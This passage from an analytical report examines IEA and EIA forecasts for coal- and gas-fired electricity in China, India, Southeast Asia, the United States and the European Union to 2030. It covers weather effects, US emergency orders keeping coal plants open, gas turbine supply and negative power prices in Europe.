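| Wind | +7.9% | +10.6% | +33.7% |
| Solar | +10.3% | +19.5% | +31.0% |

Thermal output fell in September and October even though hydropower was very weak. Coal plants usually make up for missing hydropower, but wind, solar and nuclear grew strongly while total output shrank. Solar would need to grow by 27–30% in 2026 to add the 320–360 TWh in the forecast. Solar output from larger producers grew that fast only in October.

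Mild weather helped reduce demand. Household consumption fell by 6.4% in October 2026, its fifth monthly fall in a row. Yicai Global's *China’s Household Electricity Use Falls 6.4% in October* (2026) attributes this mainly to milder temperatures and a high level in October 2025, when unusual heat in southern China had raised demand. A hot summer in 2027 could therefore bring back some of the lost coal-fired output.

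The IEA's revised July forecast for China's demand also looks too high. It put growth in 2026 at 5.5%, above the 4.9% average in the February forecast. Myllyvirta's figures imply that demand grew by less than 55 TWh in the third quarter, or under 2%, since China uses about 2,900 TWh in those three months. Demand would have to grow by nearly 7% in the other three quarters to reach 5.5% for the year. Larger producers' output rose by only 1.8% from January to October, and the rooftop solar missing from that figure doesn't seem enough to make up the difference.

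Coal-fired output was close to flat over the first ten months of the year. It rose by about 80 TWh in the first half, fell by around 50 TWh in the third quarter and fell by perhaps another 30 TWh in October, if coal declined as fast as thermal output as a whole. These are rough estimates, and November and December could move the annual total either way. The IEA expects the power sector's coal use to decline slightly in 2027 as renewable output grows and grids absorb it better.

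## India and Southeast Asia: coal falls in 2025, then is forecast to grow

India's coal plants generate roughly a quarter as much electricity as China's. Their output fell in 2025, as China's did, but the IEA expects India's to grow by about 2.5% a year to 2030. Southeast Asia's coal-fired output rose in 2025, and the IEA expects it to grow by 4% a year. India and Southeast Asia together would add about 340 TWh by 2030, so coal-fired output in the rest of the world would have to fall by more than 800 TWh for the global total to fall by the forecast 476 TWh.

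### Why India's coal-fired output fell

Coal-fired output in India fell by 3.2% in 2025, after rising by 5% in 2024. Coal and gas plants had less demand to meet because total demand grew by only 1.4%, after four years of growth above 6%, while renewable output rose by 82 TWh, or 20%, India's largest annual increase on record. Solar grew by 24%, wind by 28% and hydropower by 14%.

Demand had grown by 5.8% in the first four months of the year. Then the monsoon arrived in May, about nine days earlier than its ten-year average. Rain cools the air and waters the fields, so people use less air conditioning and farmers run their irrigation pumps less. The IEA reports that cooling degree days, a measure of how hot it is and for how long, were more than 7% lower than in 2024. Industrial activity also slowed.

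The weather affects demand much more than it used to, because Indians own more air conditioners and electric pumps. In Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, one extra degree of heat adds five times as much to peak demand as it did in 2017. Steady rain of 1 mm an hour lowers the state's daily peak by nearly 5.5 GW, compared with less than 1 GW in 2017.

### Weather and new capacity

Myllyvirta (2026), in *Coal power drops in China and India for first time*, attributes 44% of the reduction in coal and gas output to faster growth in clean energy, 36% to milder weather and 20% to slower underlying growth in demand. He estimated these shares by comparing 2025 with the trend from 2019 to 2024.

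These percentages are shares of the gap between actual output and the trend, which is larger than the fall itself. India's total generation grew by 21 TWh in 2025, compared with an average of 85 TWh a year over the earlier period. Non-fossil output grew by 71 TWh, so coal and gas output fell by about 50 TWh. Myllyvirta's percentages imply that coal and gas output was about 114 TWh below the trend, with clean energy responsible for 50 TWh of the gap, mild weather for 41 TWh and slower underlying demand for 23 TWh. With normal temperatures, coal and gas output would therefore have fallen by only about 9 TWh.

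Weather also contributed to the growth in clean energy. Hydropower supplied about 21 TWh of that growth, according to Ember, and the IEA links the increase in the first half of the year to better water conditions. If hydropower had grown by 2.5%, as it did in 2024, coal and gas output would probably have risen slightly. The weather may also have raised wind output, which grew by 28% even though developers added only about 6 GW to a fleet of more than 50 GW. New solar and wind capacity seems to have been enough to stop coal from growing in 2025, but not to reduce it without favourable weather.

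### The forecast to 2030

The IEA expects India's electricity demand to grow by 6.4% a year, assuming normal weather. Industry accounts for about a third of the growth and cooling for more than a fifth. Solar meets around half of the additional demand and coal a quarter, with wind, nuclear, hydropower and gas supplying the rest.

Coal's share of India's generation falls from around 70% to 60%, even though coal plants generate more electricity every year. If India generated 100 units of electricity in 2025, 70 of them from coal, five years of growth at 6.4% would raise the total to 136 units, and five years at 2.5% would raise coal generation to 79. Coal would then supply 58% of the total, close to the IEA's rounded figure of 60%.

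*Electricity 2026* gives two growth forecasts for India's coal-fired output, around 2.5% a year in its supply chapter and 2.3% in its regional chapter. Either rate would add 180–195 TWh over five years, and the difference between them is only about 16 TWh by 2030.

The forecast solar growth of 24% a year implies that the annual increase in output will rise from 33 TWh in 2025 to about 40 TWh in 2026 and about 95 TWh in 2030.

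### Coal output rises in 2026

In July 2026 the IEA expected India's electricity demand to grow by 7% that year, and it warned that a strong El Niño could raise cooling demand and reduce hydropower. Both happened, and coal-fired output rose every month from April to November, according to Business Standard's *Coal-fired power generation rises for eighth month in November* (2026), while hydropower fell for seven months in a row.

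The table combines November data from that article, October data from Makhana Mornings' *October's power mix shifts* (2026), and July to September data from Sivalingam's *Quarterly energy snapshot for India* (2026). The last row covers solar, wind and other renewables except large hydropower, and its first figure is an estimate from Sivalingam's data.

| Change from a year earlier | July–September 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
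|---|---|---|---|
| Total generation | +11% | +21.1% | +11.1% |
| Coal | +12.5% | +25.7% | +11.2% |
| Hydropower | −20% | −26% | −23.5% |
| Other renewables | About +34% | +34.7% | +29.8% |

Demand growth in 2026 will probably exceed the 7% the IEA forecasts. Zawya's *India coal-fired power output in June rises to highest since November 2023* reports that total generation also rose by 10.4% in June. Generation from June to November was therefore about 12.5% higher than a year earlier, so growth of 1.5% in the other half of the year would bring the annual figure to 7%.

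Coal-fired output rose by 39 TWh from July to September, more than a full year's growth at the forecast rate. If coal supplied about two-thirds of India's electricity in October and November 2025, the increase over the five months from July was a little over 70 TWh. That is well above the 46 TWh drop Myllyvirta estimates for 2025, so output in 2026 will very likely exceed its 2024 level too. But growth may average only 1–2% a year over 2025 and 2026.

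Plants burned coal faster than suppliers could deliver it. Deliveries reached a record 2.6 million tonnes a day in October, but 96 plants had less than three days' stock on the 19th, according to Business Standard's *Coal supply to power plants to normalise soon* (2026).

El Niño accounts for a good part of the increase. Sivalingam's figures imply that hydropower output fell by about 15 TWh in July to September, while total generation rose by about 53 TWh. Wind, solar and nuclear supplied about 29 TWh of that rise. Coal supplied the other 24 TWh and also replaced the lost hydropower. If demand had grown by 6.4% and hydropower had stayed level, coal-fired output would have risen by only about 2 TWh. These months are favourable for wind power, so the same calculation might give a larger rise in coal at other times of year. Still, it suggests that coal growth in 2026 is above the underlying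 rate, much as it was below it in 2025.

### Could India's coal power peak before 2030?

Myllyvirta argues that it could, even if demand growth accelerates again, provided India meets its target of 500 GW of non-fossil capacity by 2030. The target looks attainable. India had 267 GW in December 2025 and, by Sivalingam's figures, about 305 GW in August 2026. To reach 500 GW, it needs to add another 45 GW a year, about as much as developers added in the first eleven months of 2025.

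Coal may still grow even if India meets the target. The IEA expects India to add almost 300 GW of renewable capacity between 2026 and 2030, which would take it well past 500 GW, but still forecasts growth in coal. So the disagreement seems to be more about how fast demand will grow than about how much renewable capacity India will build.

In the IEA's forecast, total generation grows by about 145 TWh a year and output from renewables and nuclear grows by about 100 TWh. Coal supplies most of the difference. If demand grew by just under 5% a year instead of 6.4%, and the other sources grew as forecast, coal-fired output would stay flat. If generation grew by only 85 TWh a year, its average from 2019 to 2024, coal-fired output would fall. But that average includes the pandemic, and demand grew by more than 6% in each of the next four years. The high growth in 2026 also supports the IEA's forecast,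 although some of it is a rebound from a mild year.

India relies heavily on coal in the evening, when solar output disappears, and its power secretary, Pankaj Agarwal, said in November that the system had "barely" met evening demand in some months. Sivalingam counts only 9.1 GWh of batteries in operation, about a twentieth of the storage China added in 2025. Storage of all kinds supplied 1–2% of India's demand at night-time peaks. Utilities have issued tenders for about 290 GWh more, and the faster developers build it, the more coal solar can displace. Cheaper daytime tariffs could also move some demand out of the evening, but they require smart meters, and installers had fitted only 22% of the approved meters by December 2025.

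The IEA also expects growth because of a large pipeline of coal plants and the long-term contracts that state electricity distributors keep signing with coal generators. The pipeline is weak evidence of growth before 2030, because about 90% of the 44 GW of coal capacity India had under construction in August 2026 was less than half finished. Extra capacity also does not guarantee extra output. Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10 year global high in 2025* (2026) reports that India's coal capacity grew by 3.8% in 2025 while generation from it fell by 2.9%. The contracts probably matter more, because they give distributors a reason to keep buying from coal plants after cheaper sources become available.

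Coal-fired generation could peak before 2030, but only if demand grows more slowly or solar and batteries are built much faster than the IEA expects. Modest growth looks more likely, with large swings from one monsoon to the next.

### Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia also had mild weather in 2025, and demand growth slowed from 8.6% to about 3%. Coal-fired output still rose by 3.1%, because wind and solar supply only around 4.5% of the region's electricity, or roughly 65 TWh a year. India's wind and solar output grew by nearly that much in 2025.

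The IEA forecasts that electricity demand in Southeast Asia will grow by 5.3% a year. It expects coal to meet more than 35% of the increase, gas close to 35% and solar 15%, or 65 TWh. Coal-fired output would rise by about 150 TWh by 2030, nearly as much as in India, which has a much larger power system. The table shows the five countries that account for most of the growth.

| Country | Demand growth per year, 2026–2030 | Share of the region's added demand | Coal's share of generation, 2025 | Coal's share of generation, 2030 |
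|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Nearly 6% | 38% | 70% | 67% |
| Viet Nam | 6.3% | 26% | Over 45% | Similar |
| Thailand | About 4% | 11% | 17% | 14% |
| Malaysia | 3.2% | 8% | 46% | Lower |
| Philippines | 5.4% | 8% | 59% | About 54% |

Indonesia has the greatest influence on the region's coal use. Many of its coal plants are captive, meaning they supply a particular factory or smelter instead of the public grid. Nickel, cement and aluminium producers need power around the clock, and those with captive plants may have no grid connection to buy it from elsewhere. The IEA cites a study for Indonesia's energy transition partnership that projects captive generation will grow by around 4.6% a year to 2030.

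Coal plants on public grids are hard to displace because many are less than 20 years old and could run for decades more. They also often sell power under long-term contracts that require the utility to pay for their capacity even when it doesn't use it, so replacing their output with solar saves the utility only the fuel cost.

Indonesia's government plan includes 4 GW of new coal plants, 10 GW of gas plants and 16.9 GW of renewables by 2030. In Malaysia's energy roadmap, gas is both a main and a transitional source of power. The IEA expects gas's share of generation to rise from 33% to 41% in Malaysia and from 62% to around 67% in Thailand.

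Grids are another constraint. Indonesia has announced a programme to build 100 GW of solar, including 80 GW with batteries in villages, partly to reduce the need for transmission lines. That much solar could generate around 130 TWh a year, twice the increase the IEA forecasts for the whole region, so the agency evidently expects little of it to be built by 2030. The agency cites technical, financial and supply-chain difficulties.

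Policy can also favour renewables. The Philippines awarded contracts for about 10 GW of renewable capacity in one 2025 auction, for delivery between 2026 and 2029, and the IEA expects renewables to reach 30% of the country's generation by 2030. In Viet Nam, the IEA forecasts that wind and solar will meet at least 42% of demand growth, but demand will grow so fast that coal-fired output will rise too.

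El Niño threatens supply in Viet Nam in particular, because hydropower provides about 73% of its renewable electricity. The IEA expects heatwaves and the need to rebuild coal stocks to support the country's coal use in 2026. Expensive LNG is a risk to the region's gas forecast, and shortages have already forced Pakistan and Bangladesh to cut consumption. If LNG stays expensive, coal could supply more of the growth, though not immediately in countries such as Malaysia and the Philippines, where existing coal plants already run at high rates and can produce little more.

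## The United States: gas, coal and data centres

Coal-fired output rose by 13% in the United States in 2025, while it fell in China and India. The US increase, roughly 80 TWh, accounted for most of the 95 TWh rise in the Americas that kept world coal output flat. Gas-fired output fell by 3.6%, or about 65 TWh. The IEA expects both changes to reverse, with gas growing by 3% a year to 2030 and coal shrinking by 6.3%.

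The terawatt-hour figures here are estimates based on data from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy. The EIA's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026) puts the power sector's generation in 2025 at about 4,260 TWh. Gas supplied 40% of this and coal 17%, according to the EIA's October *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

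### How dearer gas moved output to coal plants

Grid operators generally use the plants with the lowest running costs first. Fuel makes up most of the running cost of a coal or gas plant, so a change in the gas price can alter the order within days, even if no plants open or close.

Gas at Henry Hub, the Louisiana trading point that sets the US benchmark price, averaged $2.20 per million British thermal units (a measure of heat) in 2024, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025). In 2025 it averaged $3.53. An efficient gas plant needs about 7 million British thermal units to generate a megawatt-hour, so its fuel cost per megawatt-hour rose from about $15 to $25. A typical coal plant needs about 10.5 million, so it is cheaper to run only if coal costs less than two-thirds as much as gas per unit of heat. That threshold was about $1.50 per million British thermal units in 2024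 and $2.35 in 2025.

The price of coal depends heavily on how far a plant is from the mine, so plants crossed the threshold only in some places. Coal plants also had room to produce more. The country has about 169 GW of them, according to e-mc2.gr's *Unpacking Trump’s Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal*. A fleet of that size would have run at about 43% of its full output in 2024 and 49% in 2025.

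Exports and cold weather probably both helped raise the gas price. US exports of LNG grew from 12 to 15 billion cubic feet a day, and the IEA reports about 10% more heating degree days, a measure of cold weather.

The IEA also attributes coal's rise to growing demand and slower plant closures, but these seem to have mattered less than gas prices. Demand grew by 2.1%, or about 90 TWh. Renewable output grew by nearly as much, with solar adding 70 TWh and wind, hydropower and other sources adding most of the rest. If demand had been flat, coal and gas plants together would have generated about 70 TWh less instead of about 20 TWh more, but gas prices would still have shifted generation from gas to coal.

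Coal plant closures slowed sharply in 2025, with less than 1 GW retired by November, compared with the 15 GW earlier projected for the year. Keeping a plant open can stop coal output from falling, but output rises above the previous year's level only if plants run more. Federal orders to keep plants open explain even less of the rise. Only one coal plant, J.H. Campbell in Michigan, was under such an order before mid-December, and it could have generated at most 8 TWh between its planned closing date and the end of the year.

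### The forecast to 2030

The IEA expects US electricity demand to grow by nearly 2% a year, more than twice the average rate of the past decade. The five-year changes in the table are estimates.

| | Change in 2025 | Forecast average change per year, 2026–2030 | Approximate change over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | −3.6% | +3% | +270 TWh |
| Solar | +26% | +10% | +205 TWh |
| Wind | +2.9% | +4% | +100 TWh |
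| Nuclear | About 0% | +0.3% | +10 TWh |
| Coal | +13% | −6.3% | −200 TWh |

Hydropower, geothermal energy and rounding account for the difference between these figures and the IEA's total increase of 430 TWh. Solar reaches 11% of generation in 2030, and renewables as a whole reach 29%. Nuclear output barely changes because reactor restarts and technology companies' nuclear deals add little before 2030.

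The IEA expects solar to grow much more slowly than it did in 2025, partly because of federal policy. It forecasts that developers will add almost 250 GW of renewable capacity from 2026 to 2030, nearly 50% less than in its previous forecast. The earlier forecast predates several executive orders and the July 2025 law that phases out tax credits for wind and solar.

Data centres account for about half of the growth in demand. Meeting that half would require roughly 215 TWh of extra generation by 2030, equal to a constant load of about 25 GW. Data centres run day and night, so solar panels without batteries can supply them only part of the time. Gas plants are the main source that can raise output in the remaining hours.

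The gas forecast is therefore sensitive to how many data centres companies build. If data-centre demand grew half as much as forecast and gas plants absorbed the whole difference, gas output would rise by about 1.9% a year instead of 3%. On the same assumption, it would rise by about 4.1% a year if data-centre demand grew 50% more than forecast.

Coal matters just as much. If coal-fired output stayed at its 2025 level and the rest of the forecast held, gas-fired output would need to grow by only about 70 TWh over five years, or 0.8% a year. The expected fall in US coal-fired output also equals more than two-fifths of the net world decline, so retiring US coal plants more slowly would raise forecast world emissions.

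### Orders to keep coal plants open

The IEA warns that its coal forecast depends heavily on plant retirements and could change because of the government's support for coal. The most direct support is a series of orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935, which lets the energy secretary order plants to run during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of generating plants.

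Until May 2025 the department had never used this power to keep units running past their scheduled retirement dates, according to Utility Dive. By the end of November 2026 it had issued 26 such orders for six coal plants. The table takes capacities and closing dates from POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) and order dates from the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Stanton's owner had planned to shut the unit down long-term but leave it standing.

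| Coal plant | Capacity | Planned closure | Orders | Latest order runs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | 1,560 MW | May 2025 | 7 | 12 February 2027 |
| Schahfer 17 and 18, Indiana | 847 MW | December 2025 | 4 | 18 December 2026 |
| Centralia 2, Washington | 730 MW | December 2025 | 4 | 11 December 2026 |
| Stanton 1, Florida | 465 MW | June 2026 | 3 | 28 February 2027 |
| Craig 1, Colorado | 446 MW | December 2025 | 4 | 25 December 2026 |
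| F.B. Culley 2, Indiana | 103 MW | December 2025 | 4 | 18 December 2026 |

These units have a combined capacity of about 4.2 GW, or 2.5% of the coal fleet. A seventh plant under similar orders, Eddystone in Pennsylvania, burns gas and oil. The department has also issued many short orders during heatwaves and cold spells, usually at a grid operator's request. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events that prompted emergency orders between 2000 and October 2026. The service's earlier count, up to June 2025, was 20.

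The orders require plants to be available, but grid operators run most of them only when they are needed or cheap enough. If all six ran as much as the average US coal plant did in 2025, they would generate about 18 TWh a year, less than a tenth of the decline in coal output that the IEA forecasts.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) credits the administration with saving more than 17 GW of coal capacity from closure in 2025. The department's orders covered only about 3.7 GW of coal at the end of that year. Other policies or owners' own decisions to postpone closures must account for the rest, and some owners might have postponed them anyway as demand grew.

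### The court ruling on Campbell

The legal basis for the orders weakened in September 2026, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the first Campbell order. The court held in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that section 202(c) applies only when a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply requires immediate action by the department in particular. Planning for future shortages is left to the states, which have regulated power plants for almost a century.

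Campbell was hard to defend on those terms because its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent several years arranging replacements that would more than make up for its output. Michigan's regulator and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the plan.

The department's case rests largely on forecasts. It cited a survey that projected a capacity shortfall in MISO's region of 1.4 GW in 2027 and 8.2 GW in 2030. The projected shortfalls may justify keeping plants open, but states and utilities have some time to prevent them. The evidence that coal plants help in extreme weather is stronger. Stanton 1 generated 66,230 MWh in the week from 31 January to 6 February 2026, during a severe winter storm, about 85% of its maximum possible output. It is still unclear whether Florida would have had blackouts without it.

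The ruling cancelled only the first order and did not require the plant to close (Greene, 2026, *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power*). The department issued a seventh order for Campbell in November and asked the full court to rehear the case (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). The court has since rejected the department's bid to overturn the ruling (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*). The Supreme Court could still take the case.

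The court's reasoning seems to threaten the other orders too, since several rely on the same kind of forecast. But opponents have to challenge each order separately, and Washington state has challenged the Centralia order in a different appeals court, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. The department can also issue a new order every 90 days, faster than courts usually decide such cases.

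Some owners don't want the orders either. Craig 1 was out of service with a broken valve when the department ordered it to stay available, and two of its owners asked the department to reconsider. Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). Environmental groups put the cost to Midwest households at more than $600,000 a day, which would add up to a similar sum.

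### How many coal plants have to close

Even if all the orders lapsed, coal-fired output might not fall as fast as the IEA forecasts. The forecast decline of 6.3% a year would take output from about 725 TWh in 2025 to 525 TWh in 2030. If the remaining plants ran as much as in 2025, owners would have to close about 47 GW, or more than 9 GW a year. If they ran only as much as in 2024, when gas was cheap, closing about 30 GW would be enough.

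Owners plan to retire about 41 GW of coal plants, though not all of them before 2030. Federal data cited by EUCI, a training company for the power industry, showed 3.5 GW due to close in 2026 and 6.8 GW in 2027. Both figures are below the required pace even if no owner postpones a closure, and owners postponed most of those planned for 2025.

Coal output could also fall as forecast without any closures, with the whole fleet running at about 35% of capacity. That would require cheap gas or a great deal of new solar and wind power, and many owners would struggle to cover staff and maintenance costs by selling so little power. Federal money could keep some of those plants open. Daly reports that the administration announced nearly $700 million in June to support coal plants and coal exports, and that the Environmental Protection Agency has repealed limits on power plants' greenhouse gas emissions.

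### Turbines for new gas plants

The forecast for gas also requires developers to obtain enough turbines. Existing plants could supply about 65 TWh of the growth, because gas plants generated that much more in 2024 than in 2025. If new plants supplied the remaining 205 TWh or so and ran at 60% of their full output, developers would have to build about 39 GW by 2030, or 8 GW a year. They would need to build less if existing plants ran even more than in 2024, and more if old gas plants retired.

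GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. By 2025 they had several years of orders to fill, and many new buyers faced delivery dates near the end of the decade. A plant also takes time to finish after its turbine arrives, so most of the large gas plants that open by 2030 will probably use turbines that developers ordered or reserved by 2026.

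Some data-centre developers have avoided both the turbine queue and the wait for a grid connection by installing smaller gas turbines or engines on site. The AI company xAI did this in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Small turbines are usually easier to obtain, but most burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large, efficient plant. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked federal regulators to speed up connections for large users. His proposal would allow joint connection applications for a data centre and a power plant on the same site.

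The EIA's figures for the power sector leave out electricity that companies generate on site mainly for their own use, so gas-fired generation could grow faster than those figures show.

A shortage of plants would first cause problems at peak demand. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, holds auctions to pay plants for being available in a future year. Its auction for 2028/2029 fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliable supply, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours* (2026). The shortfall is larger than the combined capacity of all six coal plants under federal orders. In May 2026 the department allowed PJM to call on backup generators at data centres for three days.

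Late turbine deliveries would give coal plant owners another reason to postpone closures. The two conditions behind the IEA's forecast are therefore likely to hold or fail together. If they fail, gas will grow more slowly and coal will decline more slowly than the IEA expects. Batteries are the main alternative for meeting short peaks, and the power sector is adding them quickly. It could install more than 26 GW of batteries in 2027, according to EIA figures in *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by* (Walton, 2026).

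### The EIA's outlook for 2026 and 2027

The gas price fell slightly in 2026, and coal began to lose its earlier gains. In November 2025 the EIA expected Henry Hub to average $4.00 in 2026, but by October 2026 it had cut that forecast to $3.48 and expected $3.16 in 2027. The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had little effect on US electricity prices. The IEA reports that average US wholesale prices in the second quarter were almost unchanged from a year earlier, while those in the European Union and Japan rose by more than 30%. US gas can reach those markets only through export terminals, and their limited capacity helps to keep US gas prices separate from prices overseas.

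Electricity generation seems to be growing faster than the EIA or the IEA expected. In January the EIA forecast growth of 1.1% for 2026, and in July the IEA expected demand to rise by nearly 2%. EconoTimes reports that the EIA now expects generation of about 4,390 TWh, which would be 3% more than its January figure for 2025. The EIA may have revised its 2025 figure since then, so growth could be lower than 3%.

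In the EIA's October outlook, coal's share of generation falls from 17% in 2025 to 16% in 2026 and 15% in 2027, while gas's share falls from 40% to 39%. If total generation grows by 2.6% in 2027, as the EIA forecast in January, coal would produce about 675 TWh that year and gas 1,755 TWh. The IEA's average growth rates would give about 635 TWh for coal and 1,810 TWh for gas. The IEA expects more gas generation and a faster decline in coal than the EIA, although rounding in the EIA's shares could explain about half of each gap.

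The difference is much larger for solar. The National Association of Manufacturers' news item *EIA* (2026) quotes the EIA's January forecast that output from large solar parks will rise from 290 TWh in 2025 to 424 TWh in 2027. That increase of 134 TWh is almost twice what the IEA's average growth rate implies for the same two years, even though it excludes rooftop panels. It is also about two-thirds of the solar growth the IEA expects by 2030. In Texas, solar parks should generate 78 TWh in 2026, exceeding coal plants (60 TWh) for the first time, according to the EIA's *Electricity generation from solar could exceed coal in ERCOT*.

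Renewables as a whole will supply nearly 28% of generation in 2027, according to the EIA's July outlook, as reported in Biomass Magazine's *EIA* (2026). The IEA doesn't expect them to reach 29% until 2030. Timing may explain part of this slow growth, since developers have a strong incentive to finish projects before the tax credits end, and additions could drop afterwards. Even so, the IEA's figure looks too low, because renewables' share would have to almost stop growing after 2027.

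The EIA has no comparable forecast for the years after 2027. Its long-term publication, *Annual Energy Outlook 2026*, presents 11 scenarios instead.

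## The European Union: renewables pass half of generation

The European Union (EU) is the only one of the four largest power systems where the IEA expects both coal-fired and gas-fired output to fall. The other three are China, the United States and India. Renewables supplied 48% of the EU's electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to pass 50% in 2026 and reach 63% in 2030.

Solar panels in the EU generated 369 TWh in 2025, according to Ember's *European Electricity Review 2026* (2026). That was 13% of EU electricity, according to a summary by REGlobal, so total generation was about 2,800 TWh. Most of the terawatt-hour figures below are estimates based on that total.

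### A year of little wind and rain

Solar output grew by 22% in 2025, and wind and solar together generated more than fossil fuels for the first time, with 30% of generation against 29%. Total renewable output grew by only about 1%, because hydropower fell by about 13% (43 TWh) and wind by around 2.5% (12 TWh), which cancelled most of what solar added. Gas-fired output rose by just under 8.5%, filling much of the gap, while coal-fired output fell by 6%, after a 15% fall in 2024.

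The IEA's figures for three large members show how much the weather varied from place to place.

| Change in 2025 | EU | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | +22% | +21% | +38% | +25% |
| Wind | −2.5% | −3.2% | +6% | −3.5% |
| Hydropower | −13% | – | −18% | −21% |
| All renewables | +1% | – | −0.3% | −2% |
| Gas | +8.5% | +4.5% | – | +5.5% |
| Coal | −6% | −2% | – | −14% |

If wind and hydropower had matched their 2024 output in 2025, renewables would have grown by about 5% and supplied roughly half of EU electricity a year earlier than the IEA forecasts. That estimate is probably a little high. French hydropower had risen by almost 27% in 2024, an exceptionally good year, so part of its fall in 2025 was a return to more normal output. Early 2025 was also sunnier than early 2024, so the weather that reduced wind and hydropower output also increased solar output.

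The weather raised demand too. EU demand grew by 0.9% in 2025, and the IEA estimates it would have grown by about 0.6% with 2024's weather. The difference is 7 or 8 TWh, far less than the loss of supply.

The carbon price is probably why gas generation rose while coal fell. Power plants in the EU have to buy an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and allowances cost around €70 in the first half of 2025, according to the IEA's *Prices*. A coal plant emits roughly twice as much CO2 per unit of electricity as an efficient gas plant, so it pays about twice as much for allowances. Countries are also closing coal plants, which leaves fewer to run in a year with little wind.

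### The forecast to 2030

| | Change in 2025 | Forecast average change per year, 2026–2030 | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | +0.9% | +2.3% | +12% |
| Renewables | +1% | +8% | +47% |
| Wind | −2.5% | +10% | +61% |
| Gas | +8.5% | −5.9% | −26% |
| Coal | −6% | −16% | −58% |

The five-year changes are compounded, so five annual falls of 16% leave coal with 42% of its 2025 output. Nuclear output stays about level, and nuclear and renewables together supply 84% of EU electricity in 2030.

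Renewables would have to add about 125 TWh a year, compared with roughly 13 TWh in 2025. The IEA expects solar to reach 20% of generation, which means adding about 50 TWh a year, slightly less than it added in 2025. The wind forecast is harder to meet. Wind's share rises from 17% to 25%, so its output has to go from falling by 12 TWh in a year to growing by about 60 TWh every year. The remaining renewables need to add perhaps 60 TWh over the whole period, and hydropower would supply most of that if rainfall returned to its 2024 level.

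The IEA expects more than 400 GW of net renewable capacity additions by the end of 2030, 70% of them solar. The wind additions are smaller but account for about half of the extra electricity, because a gigawatt of wind turbines generates two to three times as much in a year as a gigawatt of solar panels.

Wind may not grow that fast. The German government commissioned a review of its energy transition in 2025, which found that solar was on track to meet its 2030 target of 215 GW but wind was likely to miss its own. Because of delays to grid connections, Germany will probably reach its goal of 30 GW of offshore wind in 2032, two years late.

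The forecast also depends on the assumed recovery of European industry. Industrial demand for electricity fell by 6% in both 2022 and 2023, rose by nearly 2% in 2024 and was about flat in 2025. If total demand grew by 1% a year instead of 2.3%, the EU would need about 190 TWh less in 2030 than forecast. Fossil-fired output could then fall from about 800 TWh in 2025 to closer to 300 TWh in 2030, instead of the forecast 500 TWh. But weak demand would also leave more midday solar power unsold and discourage some developers from building.

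### Connection queues, curtailment and negative prices

Solar and wind projects take one to five years to build, while new grid infrastructure takes five to fifteen years to plan, permit and complete, according to the IEA. Projects therefore have to wait for grid connections, and the worldwide queue has grown to more than 2,500 GW. The prices of key grid components have also nearly doubled in five years. The IEA estimates that annual grid investment, now $400 billion, has to rise by about half by 2030 to meet the demand it forecasts.

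Delays on this scale matter for the world forecast because each 100 GW of solar parks delayed by another year means roughly 100 TWh less output, nearly a tenth of what renewables have to add annually.

However, connection queues overstate how much developers would build. German grid operators have received connection applications for more than 720 GW of large batteries, nearly six times the world's utility-scale battery capacity at the end of 2024. Only 78 GW had confirmed connection agreements. Operators handle applications in order of arrival, which encourages developers to apply early and repeatedly, and serious projects can wait for years behind speculative ones.

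Projects that get connected may still face curtailment. If wind farms on one side of a bottleneck produce more than the lines can carry, German grid operators turn some of them down and tell plants on the other side to produce more. Customers can pay for both the lost wind power and its replacement. Operators cannot control more than 40% of Germany's installed solar systems, so the cuts fall on the plants they can control. China has the same problem on a larger scale.

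Even with unlimited power lines, Europe would have more electricity than anyone wanted on some sunny weekends. Wholesale prices can then fall below zero, so sellers pay buyers to take their electricity. A wind farm that receives a subsidy of €50 per megawatt-hour still gains by selling at −€20, and the owner of a plant that is expensive to stop and restart may prefer to pay buyers for a few hours rather than shut down. Households seldom benefit directly because most pay rates set in advance (Fortune, 2026).

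In Spain, wholesale prices were negative in 17% of hours in the first half of 2026, or about four hours a day on average, up from 10% a year earlier, according to the IEA. In Sweden and Finland, the figure fell from around 6% to 2% as both supply and demand became more flexible, so negative prices do not have to become more common as the share of renewables grows.

Negative prices threaten the forecast mainly by making new solar parks less profitable. All the panels in a region produce at about the same time, so each new park lowers the price the others receive. The IEA finds that solar's capture rate, the average price a solar park earns as a share of the average market price, is falling. Subsidies can protect developers, but they may also keep plants running when nobody needs their output. France changed its support rules in 2025 to weaken the incentive to produce when prices are negative.

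### Batteries, flexible demand and conditional connections

Battery operators earn money from the same price swings that hurt solar parks. They charge their batteries around midday, which raises the lowest prices, and sell the power in the evening, which lowers the highest ones. During the June 2026 heatwaves, the gap between the lowest and highest prices reached $600 per megawatt-hour in several European markets.

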